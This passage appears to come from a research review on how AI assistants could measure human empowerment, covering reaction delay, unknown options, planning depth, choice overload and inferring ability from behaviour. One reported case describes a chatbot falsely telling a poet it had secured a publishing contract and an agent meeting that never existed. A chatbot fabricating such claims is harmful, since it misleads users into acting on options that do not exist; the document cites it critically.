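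The estimate also describes what people do, so it is closer to effective empowerment than to channel capacity. A typist who could type random letters and spaces as fast as English would produce about 48 bits per second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* adds that existing estimates come from natural bodies and fixed interfaces. Those estimates are weak evidence about what someone could do with a new assistive device.

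Still, a rough limit can help identify a badly chosen time step. In *Skilled motor control of an inverted pendulum implies low entropy of states* (Catenacci Volpi, Greaves and colleagues, 2023), 36 people tried to balance a simulated pendulum upright by pressing a left key, a right key or neither. The program recorded their choice about 59 times a second. Treating each record as a free choice would imply that a player makes 93 bits of choices per second, far above the limit of 10 bits per second. On the open grid, where each move carries at most 2.32 bits, the limit would matter only for someone who made more than four moves a second.

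### Reacting to an old state

A limit on bits per second does not determine how long a person takes to respond. Someone with perfectly steady hands might still act on how the world looked a quarter of a second ago.

The pendulum shows the difference. It leans away from upright by a small angle φ, in radians, and moves according to

φ″ = φ/L + u

where φ″ is the angular acceleration, L is the pendulum's length in metres and u is the push from the keys, which in the experiment was 0.27 in either direction. (The simulation used a gravity of 1 m/s², about a tenth of the Earth's.)

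If the shortest pendulum in the experiment, 0.2 m long, unexpectedly ends up at rest with a lean of 2.5° (0.044 radians), gravity accelerates it outwards at 0.22. The key can push it back at 0.27, so a person who reacts instantly can stop it from falling.

By the time a person with a 250-millisecond reaction time presses the key, the pendulum leans 2.9° and is moving outwards at 3.3° per second. The key's push is still slightly stronger than gravity at that angle, but it can't stop the pendulum before 3.1°. Beyond that angle gravity is stronger, so the pendulum falls.

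If the only outcomes that count are staying up and falling over, the person has 1 bit of empowerment with no delay, since they can bring about either one. With a delay of 250 milliseconds they have 0 bits, even without any slip or tremor.

For this equation, the largest lean from which the person can recover is

largest lean = 0.27 × L × e^(−delay/√L)

With no delay, the range is 3.1° for the 0.2 m pendulum and 13.9° for the longest, 0.9 m pendulum. A 250-millisecond delay reduces these to 1.8° and 10.7°. The same person with the same delay loses 43% of the range with the short pendulum and 23% with the long one, because the short one falls faster.

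A limit of 10 bits per second wouldn't reveal this problem. Without observations, uncertainty about the short pendulum's position grows by about 3.2 bits per second, so a person needs at least that much information per second to keep track of it, which is well within the limit.

In such situations, the standard empowerment calculation underestimates a person's control in one way and overestimates it in another. Its fixed scripts leave out the corrections a person would make, which lowers the estimate. But each script also starts immediately from the pendulum's true current state, with the right key already down, which raises it. In the example, the right script saves the pendulum when the person fails to.

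The reactive calculation that Tiomkin and colleagues used on the windy bridge corrects only the first error. To include the delay, the modeller could assume that the person continues what they were already doing for the first 250 milliseconds, and let only later actions depend on what they have since seen. People can avoid the delay when they see a disturbance coming, so the modeller would also have to decide which disturbances are surprises.

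Effective empowerment accounts for reaction time because the delay is already in the recorded actions. Heitzig and Potham's approach could account for it by adding what the person last saw to the description of the situation. If the model leaves out the delay, fitting β will hide the mistake by treating slow reactions as bad choices. A person who keeps dropping the pendulum would get a low β, and an assistant that used the same β for menus would shorten them for someone who reads and chooses well.

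### What skilled balancing looks like in bits

The pendulum experiment also tested how information measures relate to skill. After practising, participants balanced pendulums of eight lengths for two minutes each. Their score depended on how long they kept the pendulum nearly upright and nearly still.

Catenacci Volpi and colleagues found that better players varied their actions more. The entropy of a player's action, given the state of the pendulum, had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the score, while the entropy of the pendulum's states had a correlation of −0.98. Good players kept the pendulum in a small region by making many small corrections in both directions.

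The third result, which bears most directly on empowerment, is that the mutual information between an action and the pendulum's state 270 milliseconds later was lower for better players, with a correlation of −0.91. An assistant rewarded for raising this quantity would therefore be rewarded for making people worse at balancing. Rewarding channel capacity would instead favor balancing, since Du and colleagues note that a pendulum's empowerment is highest when it is upright.

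This doesn't refute effective empowerment, which measures what an action adds for somebody who already knows the current state. Catenacci Volpi and colleagues didn't condition on the current state in this calculation. The amount an action adds can't exceed the entropy of the action given the state, and that entropy rose with skill. The better players might score higher on the full definition, which would reverse the ranking.

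The correlation with action entropy should also be read with some caution, because the method probably understates the entropy of poor players. The researchers divided the pendulum's possible states into 200,000 cells but had only about 7,000 samples per trial. A cell visited once shows no variation in action, however erratic the player is, and poor players swing the pendulum through many cells. In the researchers' simulations, very strong noise made a controller's actions depend less on the pendulum's state, which should have made this entropy high, but the measured value fell. The result for mutual information is more reliable, because a second method that doesn't divide the states into cells gave consistent results.

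### AvE's simulated pilots

Before their Lunar Lander study with real players, Du and colleagues tested the copilot on simulated pilots with different physical limits. They first trained a good pilot that knew where to land, and then impaired it in four ways:

- The laggy pilot repeated its previous action with a probability of 85% at each step.
- The noisy pilot took a wrong action 30% of the time.
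- The sensor pilot steered left or right towards the goal but never used the main thruster.
- The no-op pilot did nothing.

They trained copilots with each pilot, both with and without the empowerment bonus, and tested every combination. The table gives each pilot's landing rate with the best copilot of each kind, averaged over ten repetitions of 100 attempts.

| Pilot | No copilot | Copilot without the bonus | Copilot with the bonus |
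|---|---|---|---|
| Laggy | 11.9% | 38.4% | 37.3% |
| Noisy | 11.6% | 8.5% | 30.7% |
| Sensor | 0% | 2.8% | 10.8% |
| No-op | 0% | 5.9% | 9.7% |

The unimpaired pilot landed 58.2% of the time on its own. The bonus made the largest difference for the noisy pilot, which the ordinary copilot slightly hindered. It made no detectable difference for the laggy pilot, where the 1.1-point gap is within sampling error.

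One plausible reason is that the ordinary copilot had already solved most of the laggy pilot's problem, so a more stable lander added little. The copilot sees the lander's current state and can act at every step, so it can fill in while the pilot is stuck on an old command.

The laggy pilot is also a poor model of human reaction time. The command in force is on average 5.7 steps old, but the pilot bases each new choice on the current state, whereas a person's newest choice is based on a state that has already passed. The bonus did help in the user study, where the copilots had begun their training with this laggy pilot, so real players evidently had other difficulties too.

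The empowerment estimate used random controls and included none of the pilots' limits, so the bonus for any given position was the same however laggy or noisy the pilot was. The pilots affected only what the copilot learned from landing and crashing. The improvement for the noisy pilot therefore shows only that a stable lander is easier for a noisy pilot to fly.

### How much detail is enough

Modeling a person's physical abilities in more detail often won't change what an assistant does. Suppose the assistant can install either four large buttons or a larger number of small ones, each 30 cm away and each opening a different room. If we count both the time to decide and the time to move, the four large buttons give a person with a steady hand 2.2 bits per second and a person with an unsteady hand 1.3.

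Ten small buttons give the first person 2.4 and the second 1.28, while four large buttons give the second person 1.33. The first person is therefore better off with the ten small buttons and the second with the four large ones. With 12 or more small buttons, both people are better off with the small ones, and with seven or fewer, both are better off with the large ones. So although one person's b is three times the other's, their best choices differ only when there are about eight to 11 small buttons.

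Delay matters more for the pendulum, because a quarter of a second turns a state the person can recover from into one they can't. A modeller can check for this by comparing the reaction time with the time a small error takes to double, which is about 0.31 seconds for the shortest pendulum and 0.66 seconds for the longest. When a menu waits for the person to answer, errors don't grow during the delay, so a slower reaction only makes the task take longer.

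An experiment could settle how much physical detail the empowerment estimate needs for a given task. Researchers would assign participants goals and give them a control to which known amounts of delay or noise could be added. Four versions of the estimate would rank the same kinds of assistance: one with no physical limits, one with noise, one with delay, and one with both. The researchers would compare each ranking with how often participants reached their goals under each kind of assistance. If including delay in the estimate didn't improve its ranking, even when the control's delay was long, the assistant could leave delay out for that task.

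## Whether options a person cannot foresee or find count as control

Someone inherits a safe with a four-digit combination lock but doesn't know the combination. They can dial any of the 10,000 possible combinations, including the one that opens the door. Because they can either leave the safe closed or open it, their channel capacity is 1 bit, the same as that of a relative who remembers the combination. Measuring how quickly and accurately each of them turns the dial wouldn't reveal any difference.

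AI researchers have used examples like this since the early years of the field. The owner lacks option awareness, which is knowing that an option exists and how to take it.

### Knowing that a combination exists and knowing which one

Philosophers distinguish general abilities from specific ones. A pianist on a train with no piano has the general ability to play but not the specific ability. The distinction works well for missing equipment, but it doesn't settle the case of the safe. The owner can operate combination locks in general and has this one in front of them. Whether they have the specific ability to open it depends on whether that ability requires knowing the combination, which is the point in dispute.

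Logicians have names for the two answers. *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* (2022) uses "causal ability" when some choice open to the person would produce the result, and "epistemic ability" when the person's knowledge counts as well. The owner has the causal ability to open the safe but not the epistemic one.

*Agents that Know How to Play* (Jamroga and van der Hoek, 2004) distinguishes between knowing that a winning strategy exists and knowing which strategy wins. *On the Relationship between Playing Rationally and Knowing how to Play* (Jamroga, 2006) illustrates the difference with a card game for two robots. The deck has only an ace, a king and a queen. The ace beats the king, the king beats the queen, and the queen beats the ace. Each robot sees its own card, and the first robot may then keep its card or swap it for the one left in the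 deck.

Suppose the first robot holds the ace. If the other robot has the king, keeping the ace is certain to win. If the other robot has the queen, swapping is certain to win, because the card left in the deck is the king. The first robot can work out that one of its two moves must win, but it can't tell which.

The formal condition that captures this is called uniformity. *Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret* (2023) writes it as

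if q ~ q′ then s(q) = s(q′)

Here q ~ q′ means that the person can't tell situation q from situation q′, and s(q) is the action that strategy s prescribes in q. A strategy must prescribe the same action in situations the person can't tell apart.

The owner of the safe faces 10,000 situations that look the same, one for each possible combination. "Dial the correct combination" prescribes a different action in each of them, so it isn't uniform. "Dial 3412" is uniform, and it opens the safe if 3412 happens to be correct, so requiring uniformity doesn't solve the problem by itself. Jamroga also requires the same strategy to succeed in every situation the person can't rule out.

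*Dealing with imperfect information in Strategy Logic* (2019) compares three definitions of ability, and the safe's owner meets all but the strictest. The weakest requires only that a successful uniform strategy exists. The next requires the owner to know that such a strategy exists. The strictest requires the owner to have a strategy that they know will work.

These definitions give yes-or-no answers, but the strictest one has a natural counterpart in bits. The assistant can calculate capacity over uniform strategies and average the results over all the combinations the owner considers possible. Suppose each attempt takes ten seconds and only the state of the door counts:

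| Time spent dialling | Chance of opening the safe | Owner's capacity (bits) | Relative's capacity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.01% | 0.00005 | 1 |
| 1 hour | 3.6% | 0.02 | 1 |
| 12 hours | 43% | 0.27 | 1 |
| 28 hours | 100% | 1 | 1 |

For a single attempt, the condition reduces the owner's capacity from 1 bit to almost nothing. Over 28 hours it makes no difference, because trying every combination in turn is a uniform strategy that is certain to work. An assistant with a long horizon would therefore again count opening the safe as within the owner's control, on the assumption that they will spend those hours trying combinations.

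Partial knowledge shortens the search. If the owner knows that the combination is somebody's birthday, they can try all 366 possibilities in about an hour. If they know that the combination is on a note in the desk, they can open the safe in a minute. "Read the note and dial the combination on it" is a uniform strategy, because until the owner has read the note, they do the same thing whatever the combination is. An assistant therefore has to model what people know about how to find information, as well as what they already know.

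### What counts as the same action

Uniformity requires the same action in different situations, so applying it means deciding which actions count as the same. This has caused a debate in stit theory, a branch of logic named after the phrase "seeing to it that". *Action Types in Stit Semantics* (Horty and Pacuit, 2017) adds explicit action types to the theory. An action type is a repeatable kind of action, such as dialling 3412, and a token is one occasion of doing it. On this account, a person has the epistemic ability to bring about a result if there is an action type that they know guarantees it.

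Jan Broersen, another logician, thinks an ordinary knowledge operator is enough. On his account, a person has epistemic ability if it is possible for them to know that they are seeing to the result. *Doing without action types* (2021) supports the simpler approach by showing that a standard version of the theory can reproduce analyses based on action types.

It may be possible to build an assistant without settling the logical dispute, but how the assistant labels human actions does matter. Suppose it learns those actions by watching people who know their combinations. It may record the whole sequence of turns as one action, "open the safe". That action is the same in all 10,000 situations and always succeeds, so the assistant estimates the new owner's empowerment at 1 bit. Recording each turn of the dial separately avoids this mistake.

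### Options that lie too far ahead

The uniformity condition deals with missing information, but people can miss options even when they have all the information. In chess, both players see the whole board, so no two positions look the same to them and the condition rules nothing out. If a position contains a forced win in 20 moves, a beginner counts as having that win just as much as a grandmaster does. The earlier example of the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet raises the same problem.

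In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) studied how far ahead people look when they play a game. Participants played on a four-by-nine board, where the first player to get four pieces in a row wins. The game is simple enough to model but too complex for anyone to search completely. The researchers fitted a model that explores promising moves and replies, and tested it against people's choices, response times and eye movements. They found that planning depth increased with expertise, both in the laboratory and in a large set of games from a mobile app.

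An empty board offers any player 36 first moves, or 5.17 bits, so channel capacity over one move doesn't measure what the expert has gained. The experts also remembered and reconstructed the board more accurately, which suggests that noticing what is on the board matters as well as looking ahead.

The study gives good evidence that no single planning depth fits everyone, but its depths don't transfer directly to other activities. They are estimates from a fitted model, not direct observations of people's thinking, and they include the opponent's replies, so someone who looks five moves ahead in this game is planning at most three moves of their own.

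People don't look equally far down every path. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) had participants move among six positions, with two possible moves from each. Participants gained or lost a known amount with each move, and had to find the sequence of two to eight moves with the best total. With eight moves, there are 256 possible sequences.

Participants tended to prune, meaning they stopped evaluating a sequence as soon as it reached a large loss. Depending on the group, the large loss was 70, 100 or 140, while the largest gain was always 140. Losing 70 to win 140 is a good exchange, but people pruned such sequences even when doing so clearly cost them money. Dislike of losses alone didn't explain this, and people with more symptoms of low mood pruned more.

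An assistant that models someone as planning five steps ahead can therefore still overestimate them if a good option begins with a large cost. A person may not consider a training course with a $5,000 fee due on the first day. Spreading the fee over a year might lead them to consider it, although the experiment didn't test that kind of help.

### Twenty steps for someone who plans five ahead

Suppose a person walks through 20 doorways in a row and chooses left or right at each. Every route ends in a different room, so there are 2²⁰ rooms, just over a million. With a horizon of 20 steps, the person's channel capacity is 20 bits.

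Suppose they want one particular room but can see only five choices ahead. They have to guess at the first 15 doorways before they can see whether the room is within reach. The probability that all 15 guesses are right is 1 in 32,768. Someone who sees ten choices ahead needs ten correct guesses and succeeds one time in 1,024.

The first person's turns still determine the final room completely, so their actions can carry all 20 bits, but they lack the ability to pick a distant room and get there. Goal-attainment power reflects this. It is log₂(2²⁰ × 2⁻¹⁵) = 5 bits with z = 1 and no discounting, and −10 bits with the preferred value of z = 2.

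Shortening the assistant's horizon to five steps to account for people's limited foresight can badly underestimate their empowerment. On the open grid, a person can reach any of 841 cells in 20 moves, or 9.72 bits. They don't need to plan all 20 moves, because someone who wants to go east can see after each step that they are getting closer. A five-step horizon counts only 61 cells, or 5.93 bits.

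The two examples differ in whether a person can tell where early choices lead. If every doorway had a sign listing the room numbers on each side, a person who looked only one step ahead could reach any of the million rooms. With z = 1, putting up the signs would raise their power from 5 bits to 20. An assistant maximising channel capacity would have no reason to put them up, because its estimate of the person's power was already 20 bits.

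### Options lost in a long list

An option can also be one step away and still be hard to find among many others. The calculation of the best menu length rested on the assumption that people choose the wrong option more often when there are more options. Experiments on choice overload provide somewhat indirect evidence about that assumption.

In *When Choice is Demotivating*, Iyengar and Lepper (2000) reported the best-known experiment on how the number of options affects people's choices. They set up a tasting table in a grocery shop, sometimes with 24 jams and sometimes with six. The larger display attracted 60% of passing customers and the smaller one 40%. Of those who stopped, only 3% bought jam after seeing 24 varieties, compared with 30% after seeing six.

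The Boltzmann choice model doesn't predict this result. Suppose all the jams are equally attractive and buying nothing is one more option. If 30% of people buy jam when there are six varieties, the model predicts that about 63% will buy when there are 24, because there are four times as many ways to buy something. A model of people who look only at the first six jams predicts 30% for both displays. Neither model allows for people who give up on choosing, so fitting β to the jam data wouldn't correct the mismatch.

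It is unclear how often people give up. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) combined 50 experiments with a total of 5,036 participants in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* The average effect of having more options was almost zero (0.02 standard deviations), but results varied widely between experiments.

In *Choice overload*, a meta-analysis with 7,202 participants, Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015) found that more options did harm under certain conditions, such as when the options were hard to compare, the task was difficult, or people were unsure what they wanted. A long list of train times is unlikely to overwhelm someone who has to arrive by nine, but a shorter list of pension plans might.

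This evidence counts against a fixed limit on the number of options. It doesn't show whether people can find the option they want in a long list, because most of these experiments measured purchases, satisfaction or regret. For example, a shopper who buys one of 24 jams may not have found their favourite. To test the models of menu length, researchers would have to tell participants which option to look for, or ask them beforehand which one they want, and then vary the length and order of the list.

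### Giving the person other goals

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a way to measure power that covers missing knowledge, short foresight and long lists together. One of his formal definitions of power averages the best result that any strategy could achieve over many possible goals. That definition counts the safe as open, because the best strategy dials the right number. His alternative is to take the agent's actual decision procedure, give it many different goals, and see how well it does:

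power = average over goals R of the result that f(R) achieves for R

Here f is the decision procedure and f(R) is what the agent does when it has goal R. If the new owner wants to open the safe, they guess the combination and succeed once in 10,000 attempts. The relative with the same goal succeeds every time. A locksmith who doesn't know the combination may still succeed within the hour, because the locksmith's procedure includes ways of finding it.

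Unlike effective empowerment, the proposal also counts a fire exit toward people's control even if they never use it, because they would use it if they wanted to get out that way.

A researcher may be able to insert a new goal into a program, but not into a person, so an assistant can only simulate the change. It then has to decide when the new goal begins. Someone who starts wanting to open the safe this minute will guess, while someone who has wanted to for years has probably asked the relative. Both starting points are reasonable, but they produce very different estimates of the person's power.

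Heitzig and Potham use a similar idea, since their robot needs a model of what a person would do for each possible goal. They note that the model can include what people know about the robot's actions. But this knowledge has to be specified explicitly, because the Boltzmann choice model can otherwise assume people know things they don't. Suppose the correct combination has a value of 1 and the other 9,999 have a value of 0. With β = 3.3, the model predicts that the owner will dial the right number 0.27% of the time, 27 times as often as by guessing. With β = 12, it predicts 94%.

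The model makes this mistake because it ranks actions by their true values, which the owner doesn't know. To the owner, every combination has the same 1 in 10,000 chance of working, and a model that used those chances instead would predict a blind guess at any β. An assistant that estimates β from familiar tasks and uses its own knowledge of the true values will overestimate people's abilities most on the tasks they know least about.

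### Telling the owner the combination

Leaving unknown options out of the calculation has its own danger, because people can learn about them. An assistant that writes off the safe may see no point in telling the owner the combination, and may see no harm in sending the safe to a scrapyard. The result depends on how the assistant treats the owner's ignorance:

| How the assistant treats the safe | Gain from telling the owner the combination | Loss from scrapping the safe |
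|---|---|---|
| Already open to the owner | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Permanently closed to the owner | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Open once the owner knows the combination | 1 bit | The chance that they will learn it × 1 bit |

(The table counts a chance of about 1 in 10,000 as zero.)

Computing channel capacity over every possible action produces the first row. It protects the safe, an advantage over the second row, but gives the assistant no reason to speak. A behaviour log produces the second row if the assistant assumes that people will keep doing only what they have done before. Only the third row gives the assistant a reason to inform the owner, and it requires a model in which being told something changes what a person can do.

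If a safe's owner has two possible goals, an open safe and a closed one, telling them the combination can raise their power under Heitzig and Potham's measure from almost 0 bits to 1. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to have an incentive to communicate well for this kind of reason.

The assistant and the owner can also be treated as a team. In Jamroga's card game, suppose one robot holds the queen, the other holds the king, and both want the first robot to win. Some joint strategy is certain to work, and both robots know this, but neither can identify it without learning the other's card. Likewise, an owner who has a safe and an assistant who has the combination can open it together once the assistant shares the number. A measure that pools their knowledge would count the safe as open before then, which removes the assistant's reason to share the number.

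Telling people about every unknown option isn't practical, and the overload experiments suggest it could do harm when options are hard to compare. The assistant has to choose which options to mention, and its choice affects which futures people consider. Eugene Yu Ji (2026) warns in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that AI systems can make some futures seem reachable while others disappear from view. Ji argues that a person may have many options and still have lost some of the ability to choose among them.

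One of Ji's cases involves a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems. A chatbot told him that it had negotiated a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan, and gave him a place to meet an agent. He prepared for the meeting, but neither the contract nor the agent existed. Because he believed he had this option and knew how to take it, a model based only on his beliefs would have counted the book deal among his options. An assistant that gets credit for making people aware of options therefore has to check that those options exist.

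Ji wants AI systems to help people form and revise their goals, and considers this most important when someone is still working out what they want. Ji's argument is philosophical and supported by cases, and it offers no measure that an assistant could maximise. But it shows a gap in the goal-based measures, which take the list of possible goals as given. A person who learns that they can afford to retrain as a nurse may gain a way to reach an old goal, or may begin to want something that wasn't on the assistant's list.

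## Telling inability from unwillingness in behaviour

Suppose an assistant's records show that someone always takes the lift. They may be unable to climb stairs, or they may prefer the lift. While the lift works, both explanations predict the same behaviour. If it breaks down, a person who can climb stairs can still choose between two floors and has 1 bit of empowerment, while a person who can't has 0 bits. The assistant needs to know which explanation is true before it decides how urgently to call an engineer, or whether it can lock the stairwell.

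### Precision and strength of preference

The Boltzmann choice model has a version of this problem. Its predictions depend only on the product of a person's precision, β, and the differences in value between options, so halving β and doubling the strength of the person's preferences leaves the predictions unchanged.

For example, Ann would pay $1 to take the lift instead of the stairs, and her β is 3 per dollar. Ben would pay $2, and his β is 1.5 per dollar. Both take the lift with probability

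1 / (1 + e⁻³) = 95%

We can't tell Ann and Ben apart from their recorded trips, however many we have, but Ann chooses more precisely. If the assistant offers each a menu where the option they want is worth $1 more to them than any other, the best menu has 19 options for Ann and four for Ben.

Goal-attainment power still has the problem, even though it gives β a fixed scale. That scale treats every goal as equally important to the person, so a β fitted to their choices also reflects how much they care. Someone who presses the wrong button because they barely care which room they get will look like someone who finds the buttons confusing.

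### Any goal can explain any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general result. They divide a person into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's skills, errors and biases. A planner and a reward function together explain the behaviour π if

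p(R) = π

The observer in this setting already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer can't help. Even so, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner (a rule that turns reward functions into behaviour) produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof picks a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants.

Results of this kind often lose their force once simpler explanations count as more likely. But the lift user's behaviour has some very simple explanations that are also absurd:

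- The person wants nothing and takes the lift anyway.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and always succeeds.
- The person wants to avoid doing what they do at each moment, and always fails.

Each of these explanations takes only slightly more code to write down than the behaviour itself, so no explanation that fits the behaviour can be much simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that for every sensible explanation, there is another of similar complexity in which the person has the opposite goals and pursues them as badly as possible.

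They also argue that the explanation most people would accept is more complex than the absurd ones, because it would have to specify, for instance, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This is a conjecture, and the results about simplicity assume a programming language in which a few basic operations are short to write.

The theorem therefore shows that inferring people's goals requires assumptions that we can't derive from their behaviour, not that their goals are unknowable. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions". People often agree about when somebody else is being irrational, so they presumably share some of these assumptions already.

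In one of their examples, Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and be relying on the odds. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have taken his confidence as a sign that his hand is even stronger. These opposite goals lead to the same call. Watching Alice play when she knows Bob's cards would help distinguish them, although interpreting that game also requires normative assumptions.

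### Learning people's biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, accept this result and look for assumptions that would be enough. They assume that a person plans the same way in similar situations, and train a neural network to act as the planner. In one version, they also use information about what the person wanted in some of the tasks. In another, they assume that people plan fairly well, so they first train the network to imitate an optimal agent and then adjust it to the person.

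They tested these methods on 12 kinds of simulated people in small mazes, including short-sighted, overconfident and overcautious ones. The score is the reward an agent collects by acting on the inferred goals, as a percentage of the maximum:

| How the method models the person | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumes optimal choice | 67.0% |
| Assumes Boltzmann choice | 79.7% |
| Learns the planner, with goals known in some tasks | 89.5% |
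| Learns the planner, starting near optimal | 86.4% |
| Learns the planner with neither aid | 2.6% |

The last method predicted people's behaviour well, even though it was almost useless for finding out what they wanted. In new mazes, it predicted 72% of an optimal person's moves, compared with 64% for the method that started near optimal. An assistant therefore can't confirm its model of someone's abilities just by checking how well the model predicts their behaviour.

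The benefit of learning biases was also smaller than it appears in the table, because the neural network is an imperfect planner. For an optimal person, inference with an exact planner scored 98%, while the two successful learning methods scored 87% and 89%. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for now, assistants need both learning from data and built-in knowledge of human biases.

A known bias can even make someone's goals easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality*, two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so their behaviour reveals nothing about the preference. An overly optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward they prefer.

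All the simulated people in the maze experiments were physically able to make every move that the model allowed. When someone can't climb, assuming that people plan fairly well is misleading, because it suggests that this person avoids the stairs by choice.

### Which measures of empowerment inherit the problem

Heitzig and Potham's robot doesn't have to know a person's current goals. They see this as an advantage, partly because other researchers have argued that goals can't be identified from behaviour. But the robot still uses a model of what the person would do for each possible goal, which is what Armstrong and Mindermann call a planner. If we can't separate the planner from the goals by observing behaviour, we can't identify the planner that way either.

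Suppose a log shows that someone presses each of two buttons half the time, but doesn't show which room they wanted. The log fits equally well whether they always get the room they want or have the buttons mixed up and always get the other room. In the first case, their chance of attaining each goal is 1 and they have 1 bit of power. In the second, both chances are 0.

The robot could get its model from experiments in which researchers assign the goals, instead of from the person's own behaviour. The theorem would then not apply, but the model would describe the people in the experiments, and the robot would still have to find out whether this person is like them.

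Channel capacity requires less information, because it doesn't depend on how the person chooses. A medical examination can show whether someone can climb stairs without showing whether they like to. The problem returns if the assistant learns which actions are possible by watching the person, because an action that never occurs may be either impossible or unwanted. Assuming by default that everyone can climb stairs protects that option for people who can, but it also leads the assistant to treat a broken lift as harmless to someone who can't.

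Effective empowerment depends only on what people do, so it needs no planner. The two lift users therefore get the same score, and locking the stairwell lowers neither. Once the lift breaks down, one will climb the stairs and the other will be stranded, so their scores will differ. By then it is too late to use the difference in deciding whether to maintain the lift.

### Arms that people could use but don't

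Medicine has long measured ability and its use separately. The World Health Organization's classification of functioning distinguishes capacity, which is what a person can do in a standard environment, from performance, which is what they do in their own. (This sense of "capacity" is unrelated to channel capacity.) Performance can fall below capacity or exceed it. For example, someone who can't walk unaided in a clinic may get around well at home with a frame and rails.

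Some people use an arm weakened by a stroke less than they could, a pattern known as learned non-use. *Advances in Stroke Neurorehabilitation* traces the idea to research on monkeys in the early 1900s. When Franz and colleagues immobilised the better limb of monkeys with damage to the nerve fibres that control movement, the monkeys recovered more use of the weak limb, and did so faster.

Constraint-induced movement therapy applies the same principle to people. For two weeks, the patient wears a splint or mitt on the better arm for 90% of the day and practises everyday tasks with the weaker arm for up to six hours a day.

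EXCITE, a single-blind randomised trial at several centres, tested this therapy on people who had had a stroke three to nine months earlier. According to *Correlation of Motor-Task Related Brain Activation Changes With Motor Performance Changes*, a report on a substudy of the trial, the therapy significantly improved how well patients could move the arm and how much they used it. Earlier treatment had a larger effect, but long-term outcomes were similar.

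These results don't show how much of the ability was there before the therapy started. *The functional significance of cortical reorganization* describes two earlier studies by Taub and colleagues, who chose patients long past their stroke. At the time, there was no evidence that any treatment could produce further recovery more than a year after a stroke, so a large improvement within two weeks was unlikely to be natural healing. But dozens of hours of practice could have created new ability as well as revealing old ability.

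Measuring ability and use separately gives more direct evidence. *Timing and Dose of Constraint-Induced Movement Therapy after Stroke*, which combines the results of many trials, reports both. In the Wolf Motor Function Test, an examiner watches patients carry out set tasks. In the Motor Activity Log, patients report how much and how well they use the arm in daily life. The therapy improved test results more than conventional rehabilitation did, and gains in everyday use were especially clear in patients whose stroke was long past. A patient who does well on the test but reports little use at home has an ability that a behaviour log would miss.

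Learned non-use also shows that a patient may be able to use the weaker arm, and want to, but have stopped trying, so "can't" and "won't" are not the only explanations. An assistant that thinks the patient can't use the weaker arm, or prefers the better one, will put the cup next to the better arm, while a therapist might put it next to the weaker one.

### Ways to find out, and what they cost

Restraining the better arm tests ability by removing the alternative, much as a broken lift does, but it is demanding. In *Constraint-induced movement therapy reduced shoulder pain and improved function* (Sefastsson, Brändström and colleagues, 2025), patients spent six hours a day in therapy for ten days, with one therapist for every four patients. Each patient therefore needed 60 hours of therapy and about 15 hours of a therapist's time. *The Effects of Modified Constraint-Induced Movement Therapy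 in Acute Subcortical Cerebral Infarction* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) also mentions the safety of the restraint as an obstacle. A patient can agree to this as treatment, but an assistant would need a very good reason to switch off a working lift to test someone's ability.

Using **known goals** is less intrusive when circumstances reveal them. If someone has booked a table at a rooftop restaurant, they probably want to get there, so turning back at the foot of the stairs is evidence that they can't climb them. But the assistant has to see the booking, which reduces the person's privacy, and assume that the booking still reflects what they want.

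In **instructed tasks**, such as the Wolf test, the goal is known because the person is asked to do something. One successful climb proves that the person can climb, but not how reliably. Even 20 climbs without a fall are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a fall on one climb in seven. A precise estimate therefore takes many climbs, which is tiring, and repeated testing is less acceptable the more dangerous a failure would be. People may also try harder when observed than they do at home, or less hard if they see no point in the task.

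**Varied incentives** can separate precision from strength of preference. Suppose the assistant offers money for taking the stairs, and consider two more people besides Ann and Ben. Cal has the same β as Ben but would pay $10 to avoid the stairs, and Dee can't climb them. The table shows how often each person takes the stairs:

| | No payment | $1 | $2 | $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5% | 50% | 95% | 100% |
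| Ben | 5% | 18% | 50% | 100% |
| Cal | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Dee | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An offer of $1 distinguishes Ann from Ben, but Cal and Dee behave the same until the offer is large. A refusal never proves inability, because a higher offer might have worked. The calculation also assumes that a dollar matters equally to everyone. The test is also risky for Dee, who may try the stairs for a large payment and fall.

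**Direct questions** take only a few seconds, though answering may mean disclosing a disability. In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, an answer is just more behaviour, and a planner that always lies would fit that answer too. It is reasonable to assume that people usually answer honestly, but honest people can be wrong. For example, a patient with learned non-use may sincerely say that the arm doesn't work. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that people overlook their own biases and that the order of questions can change what they say about their values.

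**Mistaken beliefs** about how a system responds require a different kind of test. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) assumes that people act sensibly according to their own idea of how the system works, even if that idea is wrong. Its program observes someone performing tasks with known goals and searches for the beliefs that would make the person's actions most reasonable. It then infers what the person expected each command to do and carries out the action that comes closest to having that effect.

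A single task isn't enough for this, because if the person is always trying to reach the same place, everything they do can be explained by a belief that every button leads there. Observing the person pursue several goals rules out that explanation. In simulations on a grid, the method could recover the beliefs of a user who had the direction buttons mixed up. It could do the same for the person who always opens the room one too far to the right, if the room they wanted were known on enough occasions. The remedy would then be to relabel the buttons rather than shorten the menu.

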